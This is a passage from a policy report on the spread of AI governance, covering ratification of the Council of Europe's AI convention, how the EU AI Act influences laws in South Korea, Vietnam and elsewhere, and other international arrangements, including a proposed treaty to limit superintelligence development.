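Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Signings have slowed partly because few eligible states remain. Until the convention enters into force, only Council of Europe members, the EU and the eleven outside states that helped to draft it can sign. None of the 27 EU countries has signed separately from the EU. Of the other 30 eligible states, 20 have signed. The remaining ten are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye, which belong to the Council of Europe, and Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru, which do not.

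The EU signed as one party, but a treaty it concludes binds all 27 member states. EU law also gives it sole power to conclude treaties that would affect its common rules. Neither rule covers matters outside the EU's authority, such as national security.

Ten of the fifteen Council of Europe members that have signed are on course to apply the EU's AI Act anyway. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway adopt most of the EU's single-market law through the European Economic Area. The other seven are candidates for EU membership, which would oblige them to apply the Act. Moldpres' *Moldova signs Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reports that Moldova will write the Act into national law as it joins the EU. The convention requires less of these ten than EU law will, so their signatures are weak evidence that it changes what governments do.

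### When the convention could take effect

The convention needs three more ratifications to enter into force, at least two of them from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the total of five but not towards the three that must come from members.

In April 2026, Moldova, Canada and Israel told a Council of Europe committee that they were working to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). If all three ratified, the convention would have the five ratifications it needs but still would not enter into force, because only two of the five, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Moldova, are Council of Europe members. A third member would also have to ratify, either one of the other thirteen that have signed or one that has not yet signed.

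Because of the three-month wait, the earliest the convention could enter into force is 1 April 2027, if three suitable ratifications arrive before the end of December 2026. The Committee of Ministers could then invite a state that took no part in the negotiations. If that state received its invitation and deposited its instrument in April, the convention would take effect for it on 1 August 2027. No government is likely to move that fast. At the speed of Uruguay's accession to Convention 108, the date would be in 2029 or later.

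The EU, one of the two parties to have ratified so far, took 20 months to do so after signing on the opening day. The European Commission proposed ratification nine months after the signing, on 3 June 2025, in a package that included its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 (CADE, *European Parliament backs EU accession to Council of Europe AI convention*, 2026), by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU handed over its ratification in Chișinău two months later.

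Bosnia and Herzegovina needed less than eleven months from signature to ratify the convention. The Council of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina (2025) had told its human rights ministry to sign and then pass the papers to the foreign ministry to begin ratification. The headline on its announcement referred to acceding to the convention, although the decision was only to sign. Such wording leads readers to overestimate a treaty's membership.

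Two earlier Council of Europe treaties also took effect after five ratifications. The table gives the time from each treaty's opening to each ratification, to the nearest month.

| Ratification | AI convention (opened 2024) | Convention 108 (opened 1981) | Budapest Convention (opened 2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20, EU | 20, Sweden | 7, Albania |
| Second | 26, Bosnia and Herzegovina | 26, France | 11, Croatia |
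| Third | – | 36, Spain | 18, Estonia |
| Fourth | – | 37, Norway | 24, Hungary |
| Fifth | – | 53, Germany | 28, Lithuania |

The AI convention has so far moved at almost exactly the same pace as Convention 108. If it kept that pace, the fifth ratification would come in January 2029 and the convention would enter into force that May. An outside state that applied at once and took as long as Uruguay did could expect to become a party in late 2031.

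The same pace is less impressive now than it was in the 1980s. The Council of Europe had 21 members in 1981, all five ratifications had to come from them, and each state needed a data protection law before it could join the data protection convention. A state can join the AI convention with measures it already has. However, the AI convention can draw on fewer European states than the Council's 46 members, because the 27 EU countries have left the matter to the EU.

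The AI convention's early ratifications come from small countries, but the history of the Budapest Convention suggests that this matters little. Its first five parties were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania. The United States ratified in 2006, Japan in 2012 and Canada in 2015, although all three had signed on the opening day in 2001. By that standard, two years without an American, Japanese or Canadian ratification of the AI convention is normal. A long wait does not always end in membership, though, as South Africa still has not ratified the Budapest Convention.

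### Three declarations on private companies

When it signs or ratifies, a state can declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Five days before Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified, the Dutch database contained such declarations from only three signatories, Norway, Ukraine and the EU.

Norway declared on the opening day that it would apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private companies. These chapters contain nearly all the duties that matter to people affected by AI, including those on oversight, reliability, remedies and risk management. The one-sentence declaration is the strongest of the three because it has no exceptions, but it has no effect until Norway ratifies.

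**Ukraine** chose other measures when it signed in May 2025 but did not specify them. The choice fits the government's published plan to give companies voluntary tools first and pass a law modelled on the AI Act later. It also declared that the convention would not apply in Russian-occupied territory until Ukraine regains full control there.

When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU "through the implementation of" the AI Act. It added that other EU laws may also contribute.

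The EU has therefore promised to do what its own legislation already required. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the convention has almost no depth for the EU. European Interest similarly describes the convention as a global baseline and the AI Act as a higher standard of protection.

The EU's choice to implement the convention through its AI Act brings in rules on frontier AI. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whereas no article of the convention singles out such models. These rules are part of how the EU carries out the treaty only because the EU had already written them. Another party could choose the same option and have no such rules.

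The convention could also make it slightly harder for the EU to weaken its own law. The EU can amend the AI Act, but it must still apply Chapters II to VI to private companies for as long as its declaration stands. This constraint is weak because a party can change its declaration at any time, and the convention's duties are so general that the EU could cut much of the Act and still meet them. The declaration also covers only activities in the European Union, so it does not commit the EU to regulating a European company that sells a system only in Africa or Asia.

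The eighteen other signatories had not declared a choice by late October. Bosnia and Herzegovina had to make one by the time it ratified.

### The dispute over the text

Civil society groups first objected to how governments were negotiating. In January 2023 the Brussels news site Euractiv reported that the negotiators had moved the drafting, at the request of the United States, into a group open only to governments that might join the treaty. Outside organisations could still observe the full committee, but they could no longer attend the sessions where governments settled the wording.

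A year later, the main dispute was whether the convention would cover private companies at all. Euractiv reported in January 2024 that the European Commission was preparing to resist an American-led attempt to exempt them. That month, dozens of organisations published an open letter against blanket exemptions for technology companies and national security agencies.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, also criticized the convention. In 2022 it wanted the convention to ban uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks, such as social scoring. In March 2024, shortly before negotiations ended, it warned that the draft could be a missed opportunity to create a strong legal framework, because its provisions were so general that states would apply them differently. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil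 society group that followed the talks, told Reuters on the day the convention opened for signature that its broad wording and many caveats raised doubts about whether anyone could enforce it. She called the different treatment of public bodies and private companies a double standard.

The final text requires every party to address the risks that private companies create but lets each party decide how. Neither the side that wanted to exempt companies nor the side that wanted a common standard got what it wanted.

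Defenders of this compromise argue that it was needed to attract a wide range of countries. The feasibility study before the negotiations had predicted that states would commit more readily to general obligations, and the negotiating governments regulated AI in very different ways. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States all had lighter rules for AI companies than the EU was adopting. A treaty that required them to copy the EU's rules would probably have attracted only European countries.

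All five signed, so the defenders were right about signatures. But none has ratified, and the critics' complaint is about what the convention will make governments do, which depends on ratification. If the five never ratify, the other parties will have a weaker text and nothing in return. Strengthening it would be hard, because any amendment needs every party's acceptance. The other parties could still follow Norway's example and hold their own companies to the full text.

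Critics of the convention have stayed involved. In April 2026 the Council of Europe's steering committee on digital technologies, which is now responsible for the convention, admitted 34 outside organisations as observers, including CAIDP, which had called the private-sector choice a potential loophole. The committee postponed its decision on another applicant, the International Network Against Cyber Hate, after the Turkish government objected.

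### The five signatories from outside Europe

The United States signed under President Joe Biden, whose administration had helped to shape the text. Its position changed under Donald Trump, who revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office in January 2025. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance warned the AI Action Summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States declined to sign the summit's non-binding declaration. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

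The convention creates no such control, since each party carries it out through its own laws, so Kratsios's objection does not strictly apply. The United States has not ratified, and the treaty databases do not show that it has withdrawn its signature. Ratifying would add little legal burden. The United States could choose "other appropriate measures", rely on voluntary commitments from companies and leave many matters to the states through the reservation for federal countries. But it would gain little, because the convention offers members no benefit like the police cooperation that brought the United States into the Budapest Convention. If the government handled the convention as a formal treaty, ratification would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

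The United States would probably have refused any text that bound companies, as Barrett's reasoning predicts. But it has also held back from a text that would require very little of its companies, which suggests that the content of the rules is no longer the obstacle.

According to the Council of Europe, Canada and Japan signed in Paris on the day of Vance's speech, at a ceremony before its event on African engagement in AI governance. No African state could sign, because none had taken part in the drafting.

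A month before Canada signed the convention, its government lost its AI bill when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. The bill would have set duties for companies that build or run high-impact systems. Federal departments have had to assess the impact of automated decision systems since 2019, under a directive that already covers much of what Article 16 requires of public bodies. Ratifying would therefore change least for federal departments. It would put some pressure on the government to cover private companies too, but a voluntary code might be enough to comply.

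Japan's position is similar. Its parliament passed a law in May 2025 that promotes AI research and asks companies to cooperate with the government, but does not fine those that refuse. Japan can join the convention and keep this approach if it chooses other measures, and it has no obvious reason to choose anything stricter. It also led the work on the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, so it already preferred voluntary rules for the most capable models.

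**Israel** signed on the opening day. Its 2023 policy on AI regulation favours guidance from sector regulators over a single law. In April 2026, Israel and Canada were the only states outside Europe to report progress towards ratification. Ratification by either would be the first by a state that is neither European nor bound by the AI Act, and so the first real test of whether the flexible text attracts members.

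**Uruguay** has the fewest AI companies of the five and the longest record with the Council of Europe's data rules. Its 2008 data protection law lets people challenge decisions about them that are based only on automated evaluation. As with Convention 108, it is joining a treaty whose main ideas are already in its law.

All five outside states that have signed have at least a partial EU adequacy decision. Of the six outside states that negotiated and have not signed, only Argentina has one. If signing were unrelated to adequacy, the chance of a split this uneven would be about one in 77. The link need not be causal, since countries with adequacy decisions tend to be rich or to have regulators in regular contact with Brussels, and either could explain why they signed.

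Unfamiliarity with the Council of Europe cannot explain the other six. Argentina and Mexico belong to Convention 108, and Costa Rica ratified the cybercrime convention's Second Protocol in April 2026. The treaty's presentation as European may have discouraged some governments from signing. When it opened for signature, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, wrote that "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", as Eunews reported. A government that wanted to keep its distance from EU rules could take that as a reason to stay out, although the convention's text is much looser than the AI Act.

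### States that took no part

China, India and Brazil did not negotiate the convention and cannot yet join it.

South Korea and Egypt, which took no part in negotiating the convention, asked in April 2026 to become observers on the steering committee. Both described their AI policies to the committee, called the convention a valuable reference, and stressed the value of aligning national approaches with international models such as the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method. Neither said it wanted to join.

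The Council of Europe had held nearly a hundred events and other activities to promote the convention in the months before that meeting, so some interest was to be expected. Observers of Convention 108 have followed its work for years without acceding, and South Korea is a likely candidate to do the same, because it already has its own AI law, passed in December 2024. Egypt would be a more informative case, because if it rewrote its rules for public authorities after working with the committee, and before it could apply, the convention would have spread some of its norms without any accession.

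## How AI laws spread without a treaty

South Korea, Japan, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have all brought AI laws into force since 2025 without a treaty requiring them to. The EU adopted its AI Act before any of the four passed their laws, so the Act is the obvious candidate for a model. It applies to many companies outside Europe, but it offers foreign governments much less than EU data protection law does.

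### How the AI Act reaches companies abroad

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers companies that place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers companies outside the EU if someone uses their system's output in the EU. Suppose a Brazilian recruitment firm runs screening software in São Paulo and sends a ranked list of candidates to an employer in Lisbon. The Act applies because the employer uses the output in Portugal, even though the firm has never sold software in Europe.

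Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* treats such provisions as a legal extension of EU sovereignty. It distinguishes them from foreign legislatures copying the Act and from companies adopting its standards on their own.

The Act has imposed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model and report incidents, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

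These duties may have more effect abroad than the rest of the Act, because a developer usually trains a model once and sells it in many countries. If it tests the model for dangerous abilities because the Commission requires it, users in Jakarta benefit too. A company that sells hiring software, by contrast, can more easily sell a version with extra human checks in Europe and a simpler one elsewhere.

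Enforcement abroad is harder. According to AI World's review of research on the Act, a 2024 study by Czerniawski found that regulators have struggled to enforce the GDPR outside the EU and argued that the AI Act faces similar constraints. The large American developers have European offices and many customers to lose, but the firm in São Paulo has much less at stake.

The EU's AI Act gives foreign companies a reason to comply but gives their governments little reason to pass similar laws. A Korean company that sells diagnostic software in Germany would have to meet all of the Act's requirements even if South Korea adopted the same law. EU data protection law differs because a single decision that a country's protections are adequate can ease transfers of personal data for all of that country's companies. The AI Act has no procedure for finding a country's AI law adequate.

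EU rules can still spread through commerce. In *The Softer Brussels Effect*, Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci (2025) describes this happening through supply chains and CE marks, the labels showing that a product meets EU requirements. His example is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but high-risk AI systems need CE marks too. A Vietnamese supplier might adopt EU documentation because a German customer demands it, without any change in Vietnamese law.

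### Recognising testers instead of laws

The nearest equivalent to adequacy is a provision on product testing. An approved organisation, called a notified body, must check some high-risk systems before they go on sale in the EU. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 39*, organisations in another country may do this work if that country has an agreement with the EU. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) states that the Commission should pursue such agreements.

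An agreement with South Korea could let a laboratory in Seoul certify a surgical robot for sale in Germany, which would save the manufacturer a second round of testing. But the laboratory would test against EU requirements, so the quality of Korean AI law would make no difference. Few products would benefit, because companies assess their own systems for most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. Of those uses, only biometric systems can require assessment by an outside body.

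### Five countries outside Europe

| Country | Status | General approach |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since 22 January 2026, with most fines deferred for at least a year | Duties for high-impact systems, generative AI and very large models, alongside support for industry |
| Japan | Fully in force since September 2025 | Promotion and voluntary cooperation, without fines |
| Vietnam | In force since 1 March 2026, with 12 to 18 months for existing systems to comply | Three risk levels and checks before use |
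| Kazakhstan | In force since January 2026 | Risk levels and some bans |
| Brazil | Passed the Senate in December 2024 but still before the Chamber of Deputies in November 2026 | Risk levels, rights for people affected and payment for rights holders |

Brazil has repeatedly postponed the vote on its AI bill. In June, the president of the Chamber put it off until deputies had reached an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported a further delay until after the elections. The bill would make AI developers pay rights holders (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). The AI Act requires developers to have a copyright policy but does not create a payment scheme, so this part of the bill is not copied from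 the Act.

### What South Korea and Vietnam borrowed

The table compares the two laws by provision. The last column gives the closest parallel, which does not prove where a provision came from.

| Provision | South Korea | Vietnam | Closest parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems with the strictest duties | "High-impact" systems in ten listed areas, with more by decree | "High-risk" systems on a government list | AI Act |
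| Bans | None | Deceptive simulations, exploiting vulnerable people, false content that harms national security | AI Act for the first two; the third is home-grown |
| Outside certification before use | Not required | Required for some high-risk systems | AI Act |
| Impact assessment | Encouraged, with priority in public purchasing | Required of public bodies for high-risk systems and those that significantly affect rights | AI convention and AI Act; the purchasing incentive is home-grown |
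| Most capable models | Risk management above a computing threshold | No special duties | AI Act for the duties, American law for the threshold |
| Foreign companies | Local representative above certain revenue or user numbers | Local contact point, and a representative for some systems | AI Act, and South Korea's own data protection law |
| Support for industry | 17 of 46 articles | State computing infrastructure, language models and a development fund | Home-grown |

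Specialists disagree about how closely South Korea's AI law resembles the EU's AI Act. Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano, in *Korea's New AI Law*, published by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, call the similarities superficial because South Korea relies mainly on oversight after a product is on sale. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes the law as following the EU's Act and one in Colorado. ITIF, a critic of EU-style regulation, objects in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) to the extensive self-assessments, documentation and risk reporting for high-impact systems. Its complaint suggests that the resemblance is more than superficial.

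South Korea's duties are close to the EU's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, a company that offers high-impact AI must manage risks, be able to explain results, ensure human oversight and keep records. The penalties are much weaker, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $21,000, compared with €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover under the EU's AI Act. The ministry is also deferring most investigations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

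The law has more articles on AI technology and industry (seventeen) than on ethics and trust (ten), according to the list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Amendments since the law passed have added three articles, all on support for AI research or use.

Vietnam borrowed more openly. Its state news agency reported that the safeguards for high-risk systems in the country's AI law drew on EU and Korean models, and it compared the law's measures to promote AI with Japan's (VietnamPlus, *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The law firm Rajah & Tann found that the legislature had taken many of the law's concepts from the EU's AI Act (Rajah & Tann Asia, *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*).

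The laws' definitions of artificial intelligence support this. The Vietnamese law, in the English translation in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the government news portal VGP, defines it as the electronic execution of five human abilities: learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and language understanding. The Korean law, in the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists the same five abilities in the same order. Five items can be arranged in 120 ways, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, though both drafters could have used a third text.

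Vietnam's definition of an AI system follows the EU's. Both describe a machine-based system "designed" to work with different levels of autonomy, which may adapt after deployment and which infers outputs from inputs for "explicit or implicit objectives". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39* gives the EU wording. Much of it comes from the OECD, whose definition the AI convention also uses, so shared phrases alone don't show that a country copied the EU. But Vietnam's and the EU's definitions both include "designed", which is missing from the OECD's 2023 definition, and "explicit or implicit", which is missing from its 2019 version. South Korea's definition is closer to the OECD's 2019 version.

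Other parts of the Vietnamese law have no European precedent. Important applications in essential sectors must run on national AI infrastructure, and the state must prioritize developing language models for Vietnamese and minority languages. The Prime Minister decides which systems are high-risk and can update the list without new legislation. The government has since listed 46 high-risk systems, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026).

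Neither law has a provision that must have come from the AI convention. Both require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and provide for human oversight, but so does the AI Act. Vietnam's Article 27 comes closest to the convention's concerns. It makes officials who use an AI system responsible for their decisions and requires agencies to publish their impact assessments, except for secrets and personal data. The AI Act also requires many public bodies to assess effects on fundamental rights, but not to publish the full assessment.

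South Korea could probably meet most of the convention's general duties with its existing law. Vietnam would find joining harder. Vietnamese lawmakers dropped a proposal for an independent national AI committee and gave the leading role to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which also promotes the industry. Vietnam's law also lacks a clear right to contest a decision made with AI, which the convention's Article 14 would require for some systems.

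### Forecasts of a Brussels Effect for AI

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread because companies would change products they sold outside Europe and other governments would write similar laws. They also expected the EU to have more influence than the United States or China. They wrote before ChatGPT's release and two years before the EU adopted the AI Act.

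The prediction about governments has held up in Vietnam and partly in South Korea. Japan chose a different approach, and Brazil has not finished its law. The prediction about companies is harder to judge, because most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for listed uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and testing arrangements the Act relies on. The regulation also eased several duties, including the one to train staff in using AI.

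But the same regulation also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and it keeps the main duties for the most capable models, so the EU was not simply retreating. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) considers another way to understand the Act, as experimentalist governance, in which authorities pursue broad goals by different means and revise their rules as they learn from experience. The package fits that description fairly well.

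Because of the EU's delay, Vietnam's duties for new high-risk systems took effect, on paper, 21 months before the EU rules that inspired them. Those rules had produced no results for Vietnamese lawmakers to learn from, so the lawmakers must have been copying a design. Governments still drafting AI laws can now see that even the EU could not prepare the standards and regulators in time.

In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Marco Almada and Anca Radu (2024) doubted that a Brussels Effect would serve the EU's own aims. The AI Act follows the EU's product safety laws, which require products to be checked against set requirements before they go on sale. Almada and Radu argued that this form gives only limited protection to fundamental rights, so countries that copy the Act also copy its weaknesses. They added that the EU was making matters worse by pushing the Council of Europe's convention in the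 same direction.

Vietnam illustrates the first part of their argument well. It has adopted the EU's risk levels, technical files and conformity checks. It has also banned false content that could seriously harm national security, and a government could use that ban against its critics. Their argument about the convention has held up less well, because the final text is not a product safety regime. However, the EU has chosen to apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act.

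### American states and the most capable models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. The law also requires reports of critical safety incidents and protects employees who warn of serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

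California is home to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so its legislature has direct authority over them. But an American state cannot join the AI convention, and its laws depend on federal tolerance. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

South Korea's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations suggests American influence, since it is ten times the EU's figure and matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The extra duties apply only to models that also use state-of-the-art technology and could have a broad impact on fundamental rights. Korean officials called their safety duties for such models a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), but the EU's duties had already applied since August 2025 and California's for three weeks.

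### Telling imitation from a shared response

Some similarities between AI laws may come from legislatures reaching the same ideas independently. Almost any legislature that worries about AI in hiring will think of human oversight and record-keeping, and South Korea's parliament had its first comprehensive AI bill in 2021, the year the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

A study could separate the two explanations by focusing on choices that don't follow from the problem itself. A risk assessment is an obvious response to risk, but nothing about AI makes 10²⁶ a more natural threshold than 10²⁵. Researchers would need to compare successive drafts in the original languages, because translation can make texts look more alike than they are. They would also need to exclude wording that both laws took from the OECD. If a Korean draft changed soon after the EU changed the same provision, that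 would be better evidence of copying than similarity in the final texts.

The EU's delay offers another test of whether the EU is influencing other governments' AI laws. The delay did not change the risks of AI, so governments responding only to those risks should have kept to their own plans. If countries with pending bills now postpone the same duties, EU influence is the more likely explanation, although they might be learning from the EU's difficulties rather than simply following it. Brazil would be a poor test because its elections had already delayed the vote on its bill.

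Showing that the convention influenced a country's rules would require a feature those rules are unlikely to have taken from elsewhere. One candidate is consultation with the people a system may affect, which is a step in the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method but is not compulsory in the AI Act's rights assessments. Vietnam's Article 27 requires agencies to identify risks, set out controls and ensure human oversight, but it does not mention consultation. If South Korea or Egypt, which have both praised HUDERIA, added such a step to their rules for public bodies, the Council of Europe would be the most likely source.

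## Other agreements that could carry AI safety rules to new states

Governments can already join several AI arrangements that require less of them than the Council of Europe's AI convention does. Researchers have also drafted much more demanding treaties on the most capable models. The table covers the existing arrangements.

| Arrangement | How a state enters | What entry commits it to | Size | United States and China |
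|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Declares that it adheres | Its best efforts, with no legal duty | 47 adherents in 2024, including the EU | US adheres; China backed a G20 version |
| Hiroshima Process Friends Group | Declares its support | Backing the G7's voluntary rules for companies | About 50 countries and regions | US only |
| UN panel and global dialogue | Belongs to the UN | Nothing | 193 states | Both, although the US opposed the panel |
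| World AI Cooperation Organization | Signs and ratifies the founding agreement | Membership of a new international body | 38 founding members, of which China was the first to ratify | China only |

### The OECD's principles

In May 2019, the 36 countries then in the OECD adopted a set of AI principles together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Any other state may join them, as the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) invites non-adherents to "take due account of, and adhere to" the text. Nobody reviews an applicant's laws first, and no parliament has to ratify the principles.

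The principles cover most of the general duties, including transparency, risk management and a way for people to challenge an AI system's output. Since 2024 they have also called for mechanisms to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

By 2024 the EU, the OECD's 38 members and eight other states had adhered to the OECD's AI principles. Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, also has eight members from outside the organization, although it is much harder to join. Other states probably stay outside the OECD's principles because a government can copy the text without adhering and lose nothing. If the difficulty of joining were what kept them away, the principles should have attracted many more outsiders than Convention 108.

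Many governments did copy the OECD's AI principles. G20 leaders, including those of China, India and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from them in June 2019, and the EU's AI Act and Vietnam's AI law incorporate the OECD's definition of an AI system. Vietnam has not adhered to the OECD principles, while Brazil adhered in 2019 but still has no general AI law.

The OECD's own 2024 review concluded that adherents were implementing the principles. The supporting figures are weak because governments supply them. By May 2023, governments had reported more than 1,000 policy initiatives in over 70 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*. Far fewer jurisdictions had adhered, so we can't tell from the total whether adherence made a difference.

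States can also work with the OECD through the Global Partnership on AI, a forum that partnered with it in 2024. India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore are members, and according to the OECD, Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026.

### The G7's code for developers

The G7 launched the Hiroshima Process in May 2023 and published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. Under the code, companies should protect their models from theft, test them for dangerous abilities, share information about incidents and publish what their systems can and cannot do. The AI convention's articles mostly leave out these rules for frontier AI. The OECD's principles contributed to the G7's work, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*.

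In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group so that other governments could support the process, and 49 countries and regions joined at the start. Members do not have to make their companies follow the code.

Companies take part directly by answering an OECD questionnaire, opened in February 2025, about how they apply the code. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, answered in the first round. The OECD published the answers without checking their accuracy. Companies with good safety practices had the most reason to answer, so the selection effect applies here too. Still, a regulator in a country with no testing agency can now compare what the main American developers say they do, even if its government has not joined the Friends Group.

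### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts report once a year on the risks and opportunities of AI. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Every UN member can take part in it without having to accede to a text that others wrote.

Neither body can set binding rules, and both exclude military AI. The panel's reports must not prescribe policies. The panel most closely resembles the UN's climate panel, whose reports gave negotiators a shared account of the problem long before governments agreed on emissions. Chayes and Chayes thought the ozone treaties became stricter because scientific agreement grew, so they would expect something similar here. But the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026,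 so the government with the most influence over leading developers may disregard the findings.

### China's organisation and the American response

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The signatories included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also names Brazil as a founder. By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

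The organisation has signed up states outside the AI convention, including China, Brazil, Indonesia and Russia. Its stated aims include making AI safe, beneficial and fair, but China says the organisation will focus on practical partnerships and building capacity in poorer countries. It is not yet fully operational, so it has no track record. Training and equipment would give poorer states a reason to join, as the Council of Europe's training did for the cybercrime convention. Whether that help comes with safety rules will depend on what the members later agree.

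The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which about two dozen countries have joined to secure supplies of chips, AI models and critical minerals. Members get access to shared investment opportunities. The State Department has drafted a letter warning 35 countries that they cannot belong to both camps and telling them to "choose deliberately", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Reuters could not establish when the United States would send it. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both camps.

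In Barrett's terms, both governments are offering benefits reserved for members. But the American offer rewards loyalty on supply chains, and a country could qualify for it without testing any AI models.

### How the Montreal Protocol restricted trade

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the best-known case of a treaty that used trade to bring in outsiders. It took effect in January 1989, after at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. Article 4 then required members to restrict trade with everyone else:

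1. From 1990, members banned imports of the chemicals from non-members.
2. From 1993, they banned exports of the chemicals to non-members.
3. They also banned imports of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.
4. They considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics that a factory had cleaned with an ozone-depleting solvent. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible.

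An outside state could avoid the restrictions without joining if it showed the members that it fully complied with the controls. The treaty could therefore change the conduct of states that did not join.

South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members agreed in 1990 to pay much of developing countries' extra cost of complying. Every UN member now belongs. The protocol's trade restrictions probably helped, but their effect is hard to isolate because the funding arrived at almost the same time and substitutes for the restricted chemicals were becoming available. There are also few cases of punishment to study if the threat worked.

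AI chips resemble the ozone-depleting chemicals because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine TSMC needs, so a small group of governments could cut off supply. Goods and services made with AI are more like the electronics cleaned with solvent, because a customs officer inspecting a car cannot tell which AI model helped design it.

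### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains fifteen draft articles for a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other states would join. MIRI, an American non-profit, expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods.

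Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

Within 120 days, each member would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, for example by measuring power use or rerunning declared work. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one. An undeclared cluster below the cut-off would therefore be of little use for banned training. A member that suspected cheating could ask for an inspection at 24 hours' notice.

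Only members could own or run large clusters, or make advanced AI chips. They could normally buy chips from one another. Scher and colleagues suggest security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure as further incentives to join.

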